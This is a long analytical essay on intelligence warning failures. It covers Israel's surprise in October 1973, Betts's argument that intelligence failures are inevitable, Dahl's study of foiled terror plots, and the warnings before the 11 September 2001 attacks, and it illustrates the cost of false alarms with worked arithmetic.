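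Marwan expected the attack towards evening. At about 4:30 a.m. Zeira told the army to expect it at 6 p.m. It began at about 2 p.m., so the army had nine and a half hours of warning instead of 48. Elazar asked at 5 a.m. for full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*. Later that morning Meir agreed to call up reserves but refused the strike.

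### The conception

The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put most of the blame on a belief it called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. On this view, Israel could judge the danger on both borders by watching the Egyptian air force. Copple writes that Zeira watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a bombing campaign and believed the air force could not act before the winter.

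Shlaim treats the conception as a belief that had once been realistic but was out of date by October 1973. Israel's air force was far stronger than Egypt's, and an Egyptian army crossing the open desert of Sinai would have been exposed to it. But Sadat had settled for a smaller war. According to Marwan's report, the Egyptian army would advance only about 10 kilometres beyond the canal, under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and then try to hold its ground. This plan did not require bombers that could reach Israel's airfields.

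American analysts made a similar mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* records that the agency also expected no attack, because the Arab armies were weaker. Its analysts had not considered that leaders might start a war for political gain even if they could lose it.

Bayes' theorem shows how such a belief can make otherwise strong evidence uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Egypt would mass its forces at the canal before 90% of attacks. If it did the same in only 10% of peaceful autumns, seeing the forces there would multiply the odds of war by nine. But if analysts believe that an exercise brings the forces there in 90% of peaceful autumns too, seeing them does not change the analysts' odds, no matter how many photographs show the same tanks.

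This reasoning was weak because, as the Commission found, the size of the forces in 1973 and the way they faced the front had no precedent. Yet analysts explained the Egyptian forces as an exercise and the Syrian ones as a defensive deployment. Syria encouraged this view of its forces by digging in its tanks, as if it expected Israel to attack.

Shai, in *Golda Meir*, describes a related belief that Israel's strength deterred both Egypt and Syria. The BESA Center (2020) reports that intelligence officers justified this belief by their reading of Arab psychology, without adding facts to support it. A post-war army investigation found that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to such judgements, and had given Israel false information about how afraid they were. Copple finds a similar confidence behind Israel's surprise at the Hamas attack of 2023.

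By Friday, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war either certain or highly likely, but the leaders who relied on the branch did not know this. The branch's summary still put the probability of war at "low", or even "lower than low". In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Gilboa describes another warning that had no effect that day, and blames a lack of dialogue between Zeira and Elazar.

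### What the Agranat Commission found

The Commission held Zeira and Brigadier General Arye Shalev, his assistant in charge of research, primarily responsible. It gave two reasons besides the conception. First, Zeira had promised that he could always give the army enough notice for an orderly call-up, and the Commission saw no grounds for that promise. Second, his branch had explained away many warnings in the last days before the war. Zeira had also held back from using additional measures that might have produced more information.

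The promise did a lot of damage because the army had planned around it. Nobody had worked out in detail how the regular forces could hold off an all-out attack on two fronts without the reserves. According to Shai, Meir had seen the difficulty and asked about the promised warning, "How will we know when we know?"

The Commission also blamed Elazar. It thought he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning at the latest, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Elazar's deputy, General Israel Tal, had urged him to call up reserves before the war, using the reasoning behind the response threshold. Tal argued that if he was wrong, they would have wasted money and spoiled the reservists' holidays, but if Elazar was wrong, they would face disaster.

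The Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It cleared Dayan because it thought a defence minister did not have to order more precautions than his military advisers recommended, and it praised Meir for mobilising quickly on the Saturday. Meir and Dayan later resigned anyway, according to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*.

The Commission also found faults in the institutions. Military intelligence was the only body that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister all received the same estimate. No one had clearly defined how responsibility for security was divided among the government, the defence minister and the chief of staff. The Commission wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad to produce their own evaluations.

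The Commission's account has critics. Shlaim thinks its members fell into some of the hindsight that Wohlstetter had described, dwelling on the signals of war and paying too little attention to contrary evidence. Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, questions the idea that a conception caused the surprise, and traces that idea to the Commission. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarises a different explanation, that Israel's leaders put too much faith in a secret technology called the "special means of collection". This could fit with the Commission's complaint about unused measures. If the leaders believed that the technology was switched on when it was not, they would have taken the lack of warnings from it as a sign that Egypt was quiet.

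The conception explains Zeira's judgement well, but it doesn't explain why his judgement carried so much weight when most of his senior analysts had come to disagree with it and Elazar's deputy wanted to mobilise.

### The alert of May 1973

Part of the answer may be that Zeira had been right before. In November 1972, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Minutes in Israel State Archives' *December 1972* record the leaders' reactions. Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Dayan expected local shooting incidents early in 1973. Elazar accepted that the probability was low but still wanted to prepare. Meir told her ministers that war was not logical and should not happen, but might. In the following weeks they heard that Sadat had given up the plan for the moment.

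In the spring, reports arrived that Egypt intended to attack in mid-May. Zeira passed them on at a meeting on 24 April but said an attack in May was unlikely, according to the minutes described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. Dayan and Elazar, in the usual account, took the danger more seriously and prepared the army for war under the code name Blue-White, but no attack came.

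Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), adds that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. After May, Elazar lost credibility when he challenged the intelligence officers. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, so he could not influence his colleagues when he was right. The episode has become a standard example of warning fatigue.

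The evidence for this claim is rather thin. Betts's source was a private communication from Michael Handel, who had written a study of the war. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that Elazar did not recommend mobilising the reserves until Saturday. Perhaps the false alarm in May had made him less willing to argue, as well as making others less willing to listen.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses the minutes of government and General Staff meetings to challenge the usual account. It argues that neither the government, the General Staff nor the intelligence services thought war was imminent that spring, and that the army had called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If the reservists were called up for the parade, estimates of the alert's cost should exclude their pay and lost working days, because the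 army would have called them up without any warning of war.

According to the article, Israel's leaders were worried that spring because the conception had collapsed. In April, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter combat aircraft arrived in Egypt, so the condition that had ruled out an Egyptian attack no longer held. Israel shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA and revised its war plans. The government then directed the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer.

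That was an excellent strategic warning, and the army ignored the directive when the time came. If the article is right, warning fatigue explains less of the October failure than most accounts suggest, because there had been no dramatic alarm in May. The lack of a case owner may explain more, since somebody needed to keep checking in late September whether the army had done what the government told it to do in the spring.

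### When a false alarm is a success

In the usual Israeli account, Egypt and Syria were about to attack in the spring, but Israel's preparations deterred them. If so, the warning was correct, the response worked, and Zeira gained a reputation for good judgement because of precautions he had thought unnecessary.

The 2013 article argues that Egyptian memoirs contradict this account. Sadat may also have intended to attack but postponed for reasons of his own, as he seems to have done the previous December. In all three cases the Israelis would have seen a quiet canal in June. Without access to Sadat's deliberations, they could not reliably tell a mistaken warning from a successful one.

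Shlaim pointed out that if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels because he has lost surprise, the prediction proves false and the analysts lose credibility. Grabo similarly observed that warning successes may go unnoticed even within the government. Marwan suggested that if the press and radio published enough to prove that Israel knew the plan, the attack might not happen, and Zamir proposed that the government consider doing this. Had it worked, Marwan's 99% forecast would have looked like another false alarm.

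People who dismiss warnings of war are usually right, because wars are rare. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

### Why leaders stop acting on alarms

False alarms can lead to a bad decision even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose the chance of an attack in any week is 1%, and a warning system detects 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. Responding to an alarm means a loss of 1 unit but reliably prevents a loss of 20 if an attack is coming, so responding is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1/20, or 5%.

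Over 10,000 weeks, the system would raise an alarm in 90 of the 100 weeks with an attack and in 495 of the 9,900 quiet weeks. The chance of an attack after an alarm is therefore 90/585, or about 15%. Most alarms are false, but 15% is three times the threshold, so leaders should respond to every alarm.

Now suppose that the leaders come to believe the false-alarm rate is 20%, although the system has not changed.

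| Over 10,000 weeks | False-alarm rate of 5% (true) | False-alarm rate of 20% (believed) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms before an attack | 90 | 90 |
| Alarms in quiet weeks | 495 | 1,980 |
| Chance that an alarm means an attack | about 15% | about 4% |
| Cost of responding to every alarm | 585 | 2,070 |
| Loss prevented | 1,800 | 1,800 |

An alarm now seems to mean only a 4% chance of attack, which is below the threshold, so they do nothing. This is the right decision given what they believe, but the true false-alarm rate is still 5%, so they give up a net benefit of 1,215 units. Responding to every alarm would produce a net loss only if the false-alarm rate were above about 17%.

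Leaders might make this mistake because about 85% of the alarms they hear are false, and they could confuse this figure with the share of quiet weeks that produce an alarm. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, notes that people remember things that happened more readily than things that did not, so leaders also tend to remember the alarms better than the thousands of weeks in which the system was correctly silent. He also concludes from the psychological literature that policymakers would rather risk a larger loss later than accept a certain loss now. Mobilising is a certain loss, so they are likely to demand stronger evidence than the threshold requires.

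Deterrence makes the record even more misleading. Suppose every response persuades the attacker to call off the attack. The leaders would then see 585 alarms, none followed by an attack, and 10 attacks that came without an alarm. The record would show no correct warnings, even though the system had prevented nine out of ten attacks.

### When to warn and when to wait

In the example, leaders either respond to an alarm or ignore it. In practice, an analyst can also wait for better evidence, but that may leave too little time to respond. Blum and Paté-Cornell designed a model to help with this choice and applied it to Pearl Harbor.

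The analyst first estimates what the adversary wants and can do. For Pearl Harbor, this meant assigning probabilities to the Japanese carriers' target and to how urgently they would head for it. She then estimates what stage the crisis has reached. For the carriers, the stages were positions on a map of the Pacific. She cannot observe the stage directly, so she updates her probabilities with each new signal, allowing for how reliable its source is. She then uses the chance that the crisis will move from one stage to another in each period to calculate a probability for each possible attack date.

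Finally, she needs to know what an alert would cost, how much the country would lose if attacked before it was ready, and how long the response would take. For each possible time of warning, she adds the cost of the alert to the expected loss from an attack that comes too soon. If the total is lowest for a warning now, she warns. Otherwise, she waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

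The island from the earlier example gives a simplified version. Suppose the battalion needs four days to get there. If the analyst warns on Monday, it will be in place on Friday. If she waits until Tuesday, it won't be in place until Saturday, leaving the island exposed to a landing on Friday. But there is a one in ten chance that Monday night's patrol will show that reinforcement is unnecessary and save its cost of 10 million, so waiting is worth 1 million on average. A landing would cost 200 million, so she should wait only if the chance of a landing on Friday is below 0.5%. Above that, she should warn on Monday even though she would know more on Tuesday.

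In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, waiting has value partly because leaders prefer to postpone losses. They based this preference on records from 1941, when American commanders wanted to delay war until they had reinforced the Philippines. They also assume that the attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never completely false. That assumption fits a country that expects war, as the United States did in late 1941, but not a case like May 1973, when the attacker might have given up.

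Their calculation for Pearl Harbor starts on 27 November and treats each half-day of radio silence as a new signal. As the silence continued, the estimated chance of an attack fell for Manila and rose for Oahu. The model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, although even on 6 December it put the chance of an attack there within seven days at only 2.5%.

The reason is the costs that Blum and Paté-Cornell chose. They assumed that an alert would cost one hundred-thousandth as much as a surprise attack on Oahu, which implies a response threshold of 0.001%. A leader using the 5% threshold from the earlier example would not have acted on the 2.5% probability. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American leaders had weighed these costs, and say that they based their figures on their own sense of history. The 2 December date therefore does not show that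 a competent analyst would have raised the alarm then.

The model needed some 14,000 estimates for this one case, although a simple rule or an automatic routine supplied most of them. It also assumes that the analyst shares her leader's preferences and can reach him directly, but five of Israel's six senior analysts had no such direct access in 1973. The model also cannot detect that the analyst's starting probabilities are wrong. If Zeira had used it, he would have entered the conception as his starting point, and the model would have based its later probabilities on it.

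Even so, its emphasis on lead time would have been useful to Israel. To give the reserves 48 hours, the government had to call them up by about 2 p.m. on Thursday 4 October. Marwan's warning reached Meir almost 38 hours later. On Thursday the official estimate was still that war was improbable, so an orderly mobilisation would have required leaders to accept Tal's argument and pay for a call-up they would probably not need.

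## Richard Betts's argument that intelligence failure is inevitable

After the war of October 1973, the Agranat Commission wanted several Israeli bodies to evaluate intelligence, so that one mistaken estimate could not mislead everyone. Richard Betts pointed out that the United States already had equivalents of the institutions Israel lacked, yet American analysts had also failed to expect the war. The president had a Director of Central Intelligence, the State Department had its own research bureau, and the CIA was independent of the armed forces.

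According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, Richard Betts had worked for the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, he argued that reorganising analysis and communication cannot prevent the most serious failures, which are failing to warn of an attack, misjudging how a war is going, and planning defences against the wrong threat.

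### Why analysts cannot be certain

Evidence of an attack is ambiguous when there is too little of it, when there is too much, or when some of it suggests that no attack is coming. Better procedures do not remove the ambiguity. For example, a rule to trust finished analysis over raw reports would have helped American leaders in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 but done harm in October 1973. Betts notes in a footnote that a Senate committee found leaders had misjudged the Cyprus crisis partly because they read the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. In October 1973, people had disregarded raw signs of war because they contradicted the finished analysis.

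A careful analyst with ambiguous evidence will hedge, which Betts calls ambivalence of judgement. According to an essay on his theory from E-International Relations, a leader who gets no definite judgement learns nothing new and can pick whichever part of the estimate suits his policy. This happened during the Vietnam War. The CIA had criticised the results of the bombing but occasionally wrote a more hopeful paper, and in June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, pointed President Johnson to one of these. Ordering analysts to be definite would not solve the problem, since Zeira was definite in 1973 and wrong.

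The remaining barrier Betts describes is that reforms decay. After a disaster, officials accept new procedures that take time and money. But a procedure that prevents one attack in thirty years will look useless in the other twenty-nine, and busy people stop following it. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who thought that in any organisation whose main purpose is something other than knowledge, usual concerns such as keeping its authority and settling rivalries between departments eventually prevail over intelligence.

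Betts concludes that many sources of error are dilemmas, in which whatever reduces one kind of error increases another. They are not "curable pathologies" like a clerk losing a telegram, which a better filing system can help prevent.

### Leaders who hear a warning and dismiss it

Even a correct estimate may make no difference, because leaders often dismiss it. Betts thought communication breakdowns were the most common cause of failure, but that preconceptions were more important and harder to correct. He blamed decision-makers more often than analysts, and analysts more often than the people who collect information.

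A leader may dismiss a good estimate for several reasons. He has usually studied the question and formed a view, so the analyst's paper is only one more opinion. The E-International Relations essay attributes this point to Stephen Marrin, who studied American policy before the 2001 attacks. The Cipher Brief also notes that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible consequences that others can trace to him, such as lost political capital or a reputation for crying wolf. If he waits, the attack will probably not come, and nobody will criticise him for ignoring a mistaken warning.

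Betts thought that analysis and decision affect each other, so the six-step chain from collection to response is misleading if it suggests that analysts finish their work before leaders begin theirs. A leader's policy influences which questions analysts study and how they answer them. During the Vietnam War, for example, the military agencies running operations tended to judge them more favourably than the CIA did, and leaders preferred the favourable judgements. If an analyst softens an estimate because he expects the leader to reject it, both are responsible for the failure. Betts therefore held that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure.

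Betts does not follow this claim consistently, because he has to separate leaders' mistakes from analysts' to say that leaders make the most crucial ones. His evidence supports the weaker claim that the two kinds of failure often occur together and that correcting only the analysts' part will often not be enough. Distinguishing between them remains useful in cases like the Army's failure to send MAGIC to Short, where no leader had rejected anything.

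### Six remedies and their costs

Betts went through the remedies that people usually propose after a failure and found that each was impractical or created a new problem.

Worst-case analysis, which treats every threat as serious, is expensive and leads leaders to stop noticing the threats that matter. In the earlier example of 10,000 weeks, the system detected 90 of 100 attacks, and an alarm meant a 15% chance of attack. Suppose that worst-case analysts detect 99 attacks but raise a false alarm in 40% of quiet weeks instead of 5%. They now sound 4,059 alarms, each with only a 2.4% chance of meaning an attack. That is below the 5% threshold, so leaders who reason correctly will ignore the alarms, even though the analysts detect nine more attacks than before.

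Multiple advocacy means ensuring that leaders hear several competing views. Alexander George, who proposed it in 1972, said the advocates should have roughly equal power, information and bargaining skill. Betts replied that nobody can arrange this equality by design. Even if somebody could, it would strengthen mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and leaders who are not experts struggle to choose between experts who disagree, so they may choose the view they already preferred. Leaders can also hear a dissenter and carry on. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memorandum against escalating the war in Vietnam, which a magazine later printed under the title "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

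Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes his own case. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how American agencies tried to make it a regular practice after the 1973 war. Everyone knows the advocate is only doing his job, so his colleagues can discount what he says, and may then discount a sincere dissenter who says the same thing. If they do take him seriously, they may give weight to an idea that deserves none.

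Consolidating intelligence agencies should reduce duplication and bring together scattered evidence. But it also leaves fewer people who might disagree with a mistaken estimate, and rivalries tend to reappear inside the new organisation. The congressional committee on Pearl Harbor wanted to merge Army and Navy intelligence, while the Agranat Commission wanted more separate evaluations. Each recommendation was a reasonable response to the failure that prompted it, but would have made the other kind of failure more likely.

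Rewarding analysts for accuracy can discourage them from warning. The Foreign Office researcher who denied every year that war was coming was right about 96% of the time, so a service that promoted people for accuracy would promote him, though he would never warn of anything. If the service punished missed attacks instead, its analysts would protect themselves by warning constantly, which is worst-case analysis again. Betts later argued that analysts can be wrong for good reasons and should not be judged only by results. Some incentives avoid these problems, such as promotion rules that don't penalise intelligence officers. Betts accepted the criticism that the military's rules had penalised them and driven good people away, and noted that the armed services had corrected this by the early 1970s.

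The last remedy is to train analysts and leaders to recognise their own biases. Leaders need this training most but are least likely to have time for it. Betts says that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. A president has far more to read. Betts also writes that "cognition cannot be altered by legislation", so Congress cannot make a president open-minded by passing a law.

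The case against worst-case analysis is the strongest of these objections, because it follows from the arithmetic of rare events. The case against devil's advocacy is weaker, because it depends on how colleagues treat the advocate, and Betts later recommended a similar practice. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence* for a CIA journal, reports Betts's proposal that a generalist known for exceptional thinking should contribute to every major estimate and argue that things may be about to change. Betts reasoned that experts usually predict better than other people, but not always in unusual situations.

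### Planning for warnings to fail

Betts still thought small reforms could reduce the probability of error. He thought the best arrangement was an intelligence director who was both a good analyst and a good politician, and who could explain to the president why the agencies disagreed and make sure the president heard an unwelcome view. But this would require a president who wanted to spend his time that way. In his later book, Betts also urged analysts to press bad news on leaders until they could not ignore it, which he called "grabbing the lapels".

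Betts also recommended what he called "tolerance for disaster". He developed the practical side of this idea in *Surprise Attack* (1982), which discussed how NATO could defend Western Europe against a Soviet attack. He argued that a country that cannot afford more forces than it needs must make sure it can use the ones it has in time, and that its plans should not depend on leaders responding promptly to a warning.

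To value such a plan in the island example, suppose the minister could keep a small permanent garrison there for 2 million a year. The garrison would halve the loss of 200 million if the neighbour landed after the warning had failed, but it would add nothing if the warning had worked, because the battalion would already be there. With a 5% chance of a landing each year, the garrison is worth 5 million a year multiplied by the chance that the warning fails.

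If each of the six steps works nine times in ten, the warning fails about 47% of the time. The garrison is then worth about 2.3 million a year, so the minister should pay for it. If he assumes that the warning will fail only one time in ten, the garrison is worth 0.5 million and he will send it home. Israel's army also assumed that warning would rarely fail when it planned around Zeira's promise of notice in 1973. The minister can make this calculation without predicting an attack, as long as he has an honest estimate of how often warnings fail.

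### The evidence from other surprise attacks

The 1978 article drew heavily on Vietnam and on studies of individual attacks. In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), Betts compared more cases. Most major wars since 1939 had begun with a surprise attack, and in most of them the victim had substantial evidence beforehand that an attack was coming. Betts criticised other scholars for focusing on how to collect better warnings, when the harder problem was getting political leaders to respond to the warnings they already had. He also objected that many theories of surprise were based on a single case, and that scholars wrote as if a country were either completely surprised or not surprised at all.

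Betts thought surprise was a matter of degree. Israel did not know the hour of the attack in October 1973, but it had nine and a half hours to prepare. A government that knows war is likely and has its troops in position can be wrong about the date and still avoid disaster.

The German invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 is Betts's clearest example of disbelief. Stalin dismissed abundant warnings, and would have dismissed any more that better collection produced. He believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that Germany might find provocative. This was a reasonable idea, since visible mobilisation can provoke an attack, but he wrongly assumed that Hitler had not yet decided to invade. Once Hitler had decided, restraint could not prevent the invasion and only left the Soviet army less ready for it.

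Stalin dismissed accurate intelligence before the German invasion in June 1941 but used it well that autumn. By October he had accepted reports that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and he moved large numbers of troops from the Far East to fight the Germans. *Intelligence Success and Failure* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) discusses a book in which Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott compare the invasion with the battle for Moscow four months later. Bar-Joseph and McDermott thought Stalin had learned from his mistake. Dahl was unconvinced, because their main evidence was that Stalin behaved differently the second time. The later reports were also easier to believe because they were good news.

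Betts counted Korea among the cases in which victims missed unmistakable warnings. That description fits North Korea's surprise invasion in June 1950 poorly, because the warnings Grabo describes from that spring probably never reached policy-makers. It better fits China's surprise intervention later that year, when the United States was already fighting in Korea. One scholar in the 2018 discussion held General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, chiefly responsible for the failure to anticipate the intervention.

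Betts's comparison thus supports his argument well for 1941 but less well for June 1950. Like nearly all work on surprise before the 2000s, it also examines only failures, a flaw in the literature that Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of misperception, has pointed out. Jervis admits that he made this error himself after teaching his students to avoid it. Leaders may have been just as sceptical before the attacks that their countries prevented, in which case disbelief alone would not explain the failures.

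### What "inevitable" means

Betts's subtitle means that some intelligence failures will always occur, though reforms may make them rarer. In the 1978 article he wrote that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error", and the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) quotes his later view that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures."

The difference is large in practice. Suppose a country faces 20 serious crises in a century and fails to act on a warning in 10% of them. It would suffer two disasters on average, with an 88% chance of at least one. If reforms halve the failure rate to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster is still 64%, but the average falls to one, which could save thousands of lives.

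Betts argues that reforms can bring only marginal improvement, because reducing one error increases another. This is more controversial than his claim that some failures will occur. His argument about reform is convincing when a service already does the simple things well, but less so when it doesn't. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, someone could have taken a minute to tell Marshall that the Army's radio could not reach Hawaii. Kimmel could have telephoned Short about the missing carriers. Neither step would have created a new problem. Betts could reply that he never denied that such curable pathologies existed, but then the possible improvement depends on how many there are, and his article does not establish that there are few.

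Michael Handel, who had studied the 1973 war, was more pessimistic. He thought research on strategic surprise had done almost nothing to help governments warn of a sudden attack, and had mainly explained why surprise is almost always unavoidable. An attacker can usually achieve some surprise by choosing the time and place, but this does not mean the defender must be unprepared. A government could accept Handel's conclusion and still follow Betts's advice to keep its forces usable at short notice.

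Neither writer could estimate how often warning fails, because successes are hard to count. Betts recognised this and found it reassuring, since the public sees each disaster but not the daily successes. However, nobody can tell from the disasters alone whether the failure rate is 10% or 1%, or whether a reform has lowered it.

### Dahl's study of attacks that failed

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tried to fill this gap by studying successes. In his theory of preventive action, a government prevents an attack when it has precise tactical warning and its decision-makers are willing to listen. He rejected the common view that the necessary evidence is usually available but analysts fail to "connect the dots".

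Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. In 15 of them the attackers tried and failed, and in nine they called it off themselves. For 24 there was too little reliable information to tell why they failed. Somebody outside the group stopped the remaining 128. Dahl recorded what helped stop each of these, sometimes listing more than one factor.

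| What helped to stop the plot | Plots in the US (of 89) | Plots abroad (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or online posts | 11 | 6 |
| Questioning of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
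| The plotters' own public threats | 5 | 0 |

Informants, undercover agents and tips helped to stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots. In a typical case, several men took a video to a shop to have it copied onto a DVD. The clerk saw that it showed them firing weapons and calling for jihad, and told the authorities. The FBI placed two informants in the group, who reported what the men intended. After watching the group for 15 months, the FBI arrested the men in May 2007 when they tried to buy machine guns. They faced charges of plotting to attack Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey.

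Some of the foiled plots Dahl counts might have come to nothing anyway. In one of his main examples, six men from Lackawanna, New York, had trained at an al-Qaeda camp but were not planning any attack when the FBI arrested them in 2002. Counting foiled plots raises the same difficulty as counting false alarms, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the arrests. Dahl also acknowledges that by looking only at unsuccessful plots, he cannot tell whether the FBI had informants among successful attackers too. Jervis makes the corresponding objection to studies that look only at intelligence failures.

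A comparison of two plots from 1993 is a partial answer to that objection. In February, Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center in New York. A few months later, another group planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other landmarks in the city. The FBI had an informant in the second group and arrested the men while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl notes that the agencies were the same in both cases, so reorganisation cannot explain the improvement. He thinks the February bombing made the police look for similar groups and made senior officials willing to listen.

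The comparison is good evidence that prevention is possible, but Betts could reply that officials became receptive because an attack had just succeeded. The same is true of Midway, which followed Pearl Harbor, and of Stalin's decisions in the autumn of 1941. It is also true of 12 October 1973, when Israel's leaders acted on a Mossad warning of a new Egyptian offensive, six days after the war had begun. Disaster does not always make leaders receptive, since the United States was surprised twice in Korea within months. None of these successes shows how to make leaders receptive before the first attack, which is the problem Betts thought no reform could solve.

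Dahl doubts that better strategic intelligence will prevent attacks. Yet the February bombing did much of what strategic warning is supposed to do, by showing the FBI what kind of attack to expect and giving it a reason to recruit informants who could supply tactical warning. Davis wanted analysts to provide that reason before an attack. If leaders had accepted such a warning before February, the informant might have been in place for the first plot.

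Dahl's theory may also explain too much. In the review *Constructing Cassandra*, CIA historian Burkett (2017) objects that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl blames the intelligence services for not making it clear or specific enough. By that reasoning, any warning that failed must have been inadequate. Dahl replied that a surprise attack does the same harm whether or not the analysts were right. This is a fair reason to study the whole process, but it gives no way to judge before an attack whether a warning is good enough.

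The theory also needs to account for how long a response takes. Marwan's report in 1973 was precise and Israel's leaders began mobilising that morning, but the reserves needed 48 hours. FBI agents investigating a small group can often wait for better evidence and still make arrests, as they did for 15 months in the Fort Dix case, but an army that must move tens of thousands of reservists may have to act before any precise warning arrives.

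Jamie Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel who reviewed Dahl's book, points to another difference between military and terrorist attacks. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information if they trust its source. Law enforcement officials want evidence that will convict someone in court, so they may set ambiguous reports aside. According to Sculerati, Dahl found that the main difficulty with military attacks was persuading commanders to accept intelligence, which is close to Betts's position. For terrorist attacks, Dahl put more weight on missing information. Betts moved some way towards this view, judging that the main intelligence failure before the 2001 attacks was collecting too little unambiguous information.

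## Summer 2001: urgent warnings without a domestic response

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda, the terrorist network that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Betts's main explanation, disbelief among leaders, only partly fits this case. Many counterterrorism officials had spent the summer convinced that al-Qaeda was about to attack, and the US government had acted overseas in response to their warnings.

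### The reports of spring and summer

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, traces the warnings month by month. Each day the CIA gave President George W. Bush the President's Daily Brief, a set of six to eight short articles. Between 20 January, when he took office, and 10 September, more than 40 of these articles concerned bin Laden, or about one every six days.

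In the spring, reports of planned attacks reached their highest level since the end of 1999. In May an anonymous caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack inside the United States with "high explosives". Nobody could corroborate the call, but it topped the next agenda of the Counterterrorism Security Group, an interagency committee chaired by Richard Clarke, the National Security Council's counterterrorism coordinator. A week later, officials dealt in a single day with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and an alleged cell in Canada. The head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that the threat was 7 out of 10.

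The reports became more numerous and more urgent in June and July. On 25 June Clarke told Rice about six separate reports in which al-Qaeda members spoke of a coming attack. Three days later he wrote that he and analysts at four agencies expected one or more major attacks in July. According to one report, something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later told the Commission that "the system was blinking red" and that by late July it could not get any worse.

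A few officials, including Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, questioned the reports, and some wondered whether bin Laden was staging the threats to study how the Americans would react. Tenet had considered this and found the reports convincing. A senior official at the Counterterrorist Center was so worried that he and a colleague thought about resigning to warn the public.

No attack came in July. New reports suggested that bin Laden had postponed his plans, perhaps for two months, and there were some signs that tighter American security had caused delays. Officials therefore could not tell whether the warnings had been a false alarm, security measures had prevented an attack, or the attack had only been delayed. The Israelis had faced a similar uncertainty after May 1973. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the surge of reports had stopped, but urged her to keep readiness high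 through August.

The reports gave strategic warning, with few details of time, place, method or target, and most of them pointed to attacks overseas. The Commission could not establish that they referred to the plot that succeeded on 11 September, and some may have concerned other plots or no plot at all.

### The brief of 6 August

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA responded with an article in the 6 August brief called "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to tell the president that the danger of such an attack was current and serious.

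Most of the article was history, such as bin Laden's television interviews of 1997 and 1998 and a failed plot against Los Angeles airport in 1999. The analysts mentioned a 1998 report, which they could not corroborate, that bin Laden wanted to hijack an American aircraft and bargain for the release of prisoners. They added that the FBI had since seen suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. They ended by noting that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations it considered related to bin Laden, and that the FBI and CIA were looking into the May telephone call.

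Bush told the Commission that he had regarded the article as historical and had found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody had checked what the investigations involved. A reader could reasonably have concluded from the article's last paragraph that someone was already dealing with the danger described earlier.

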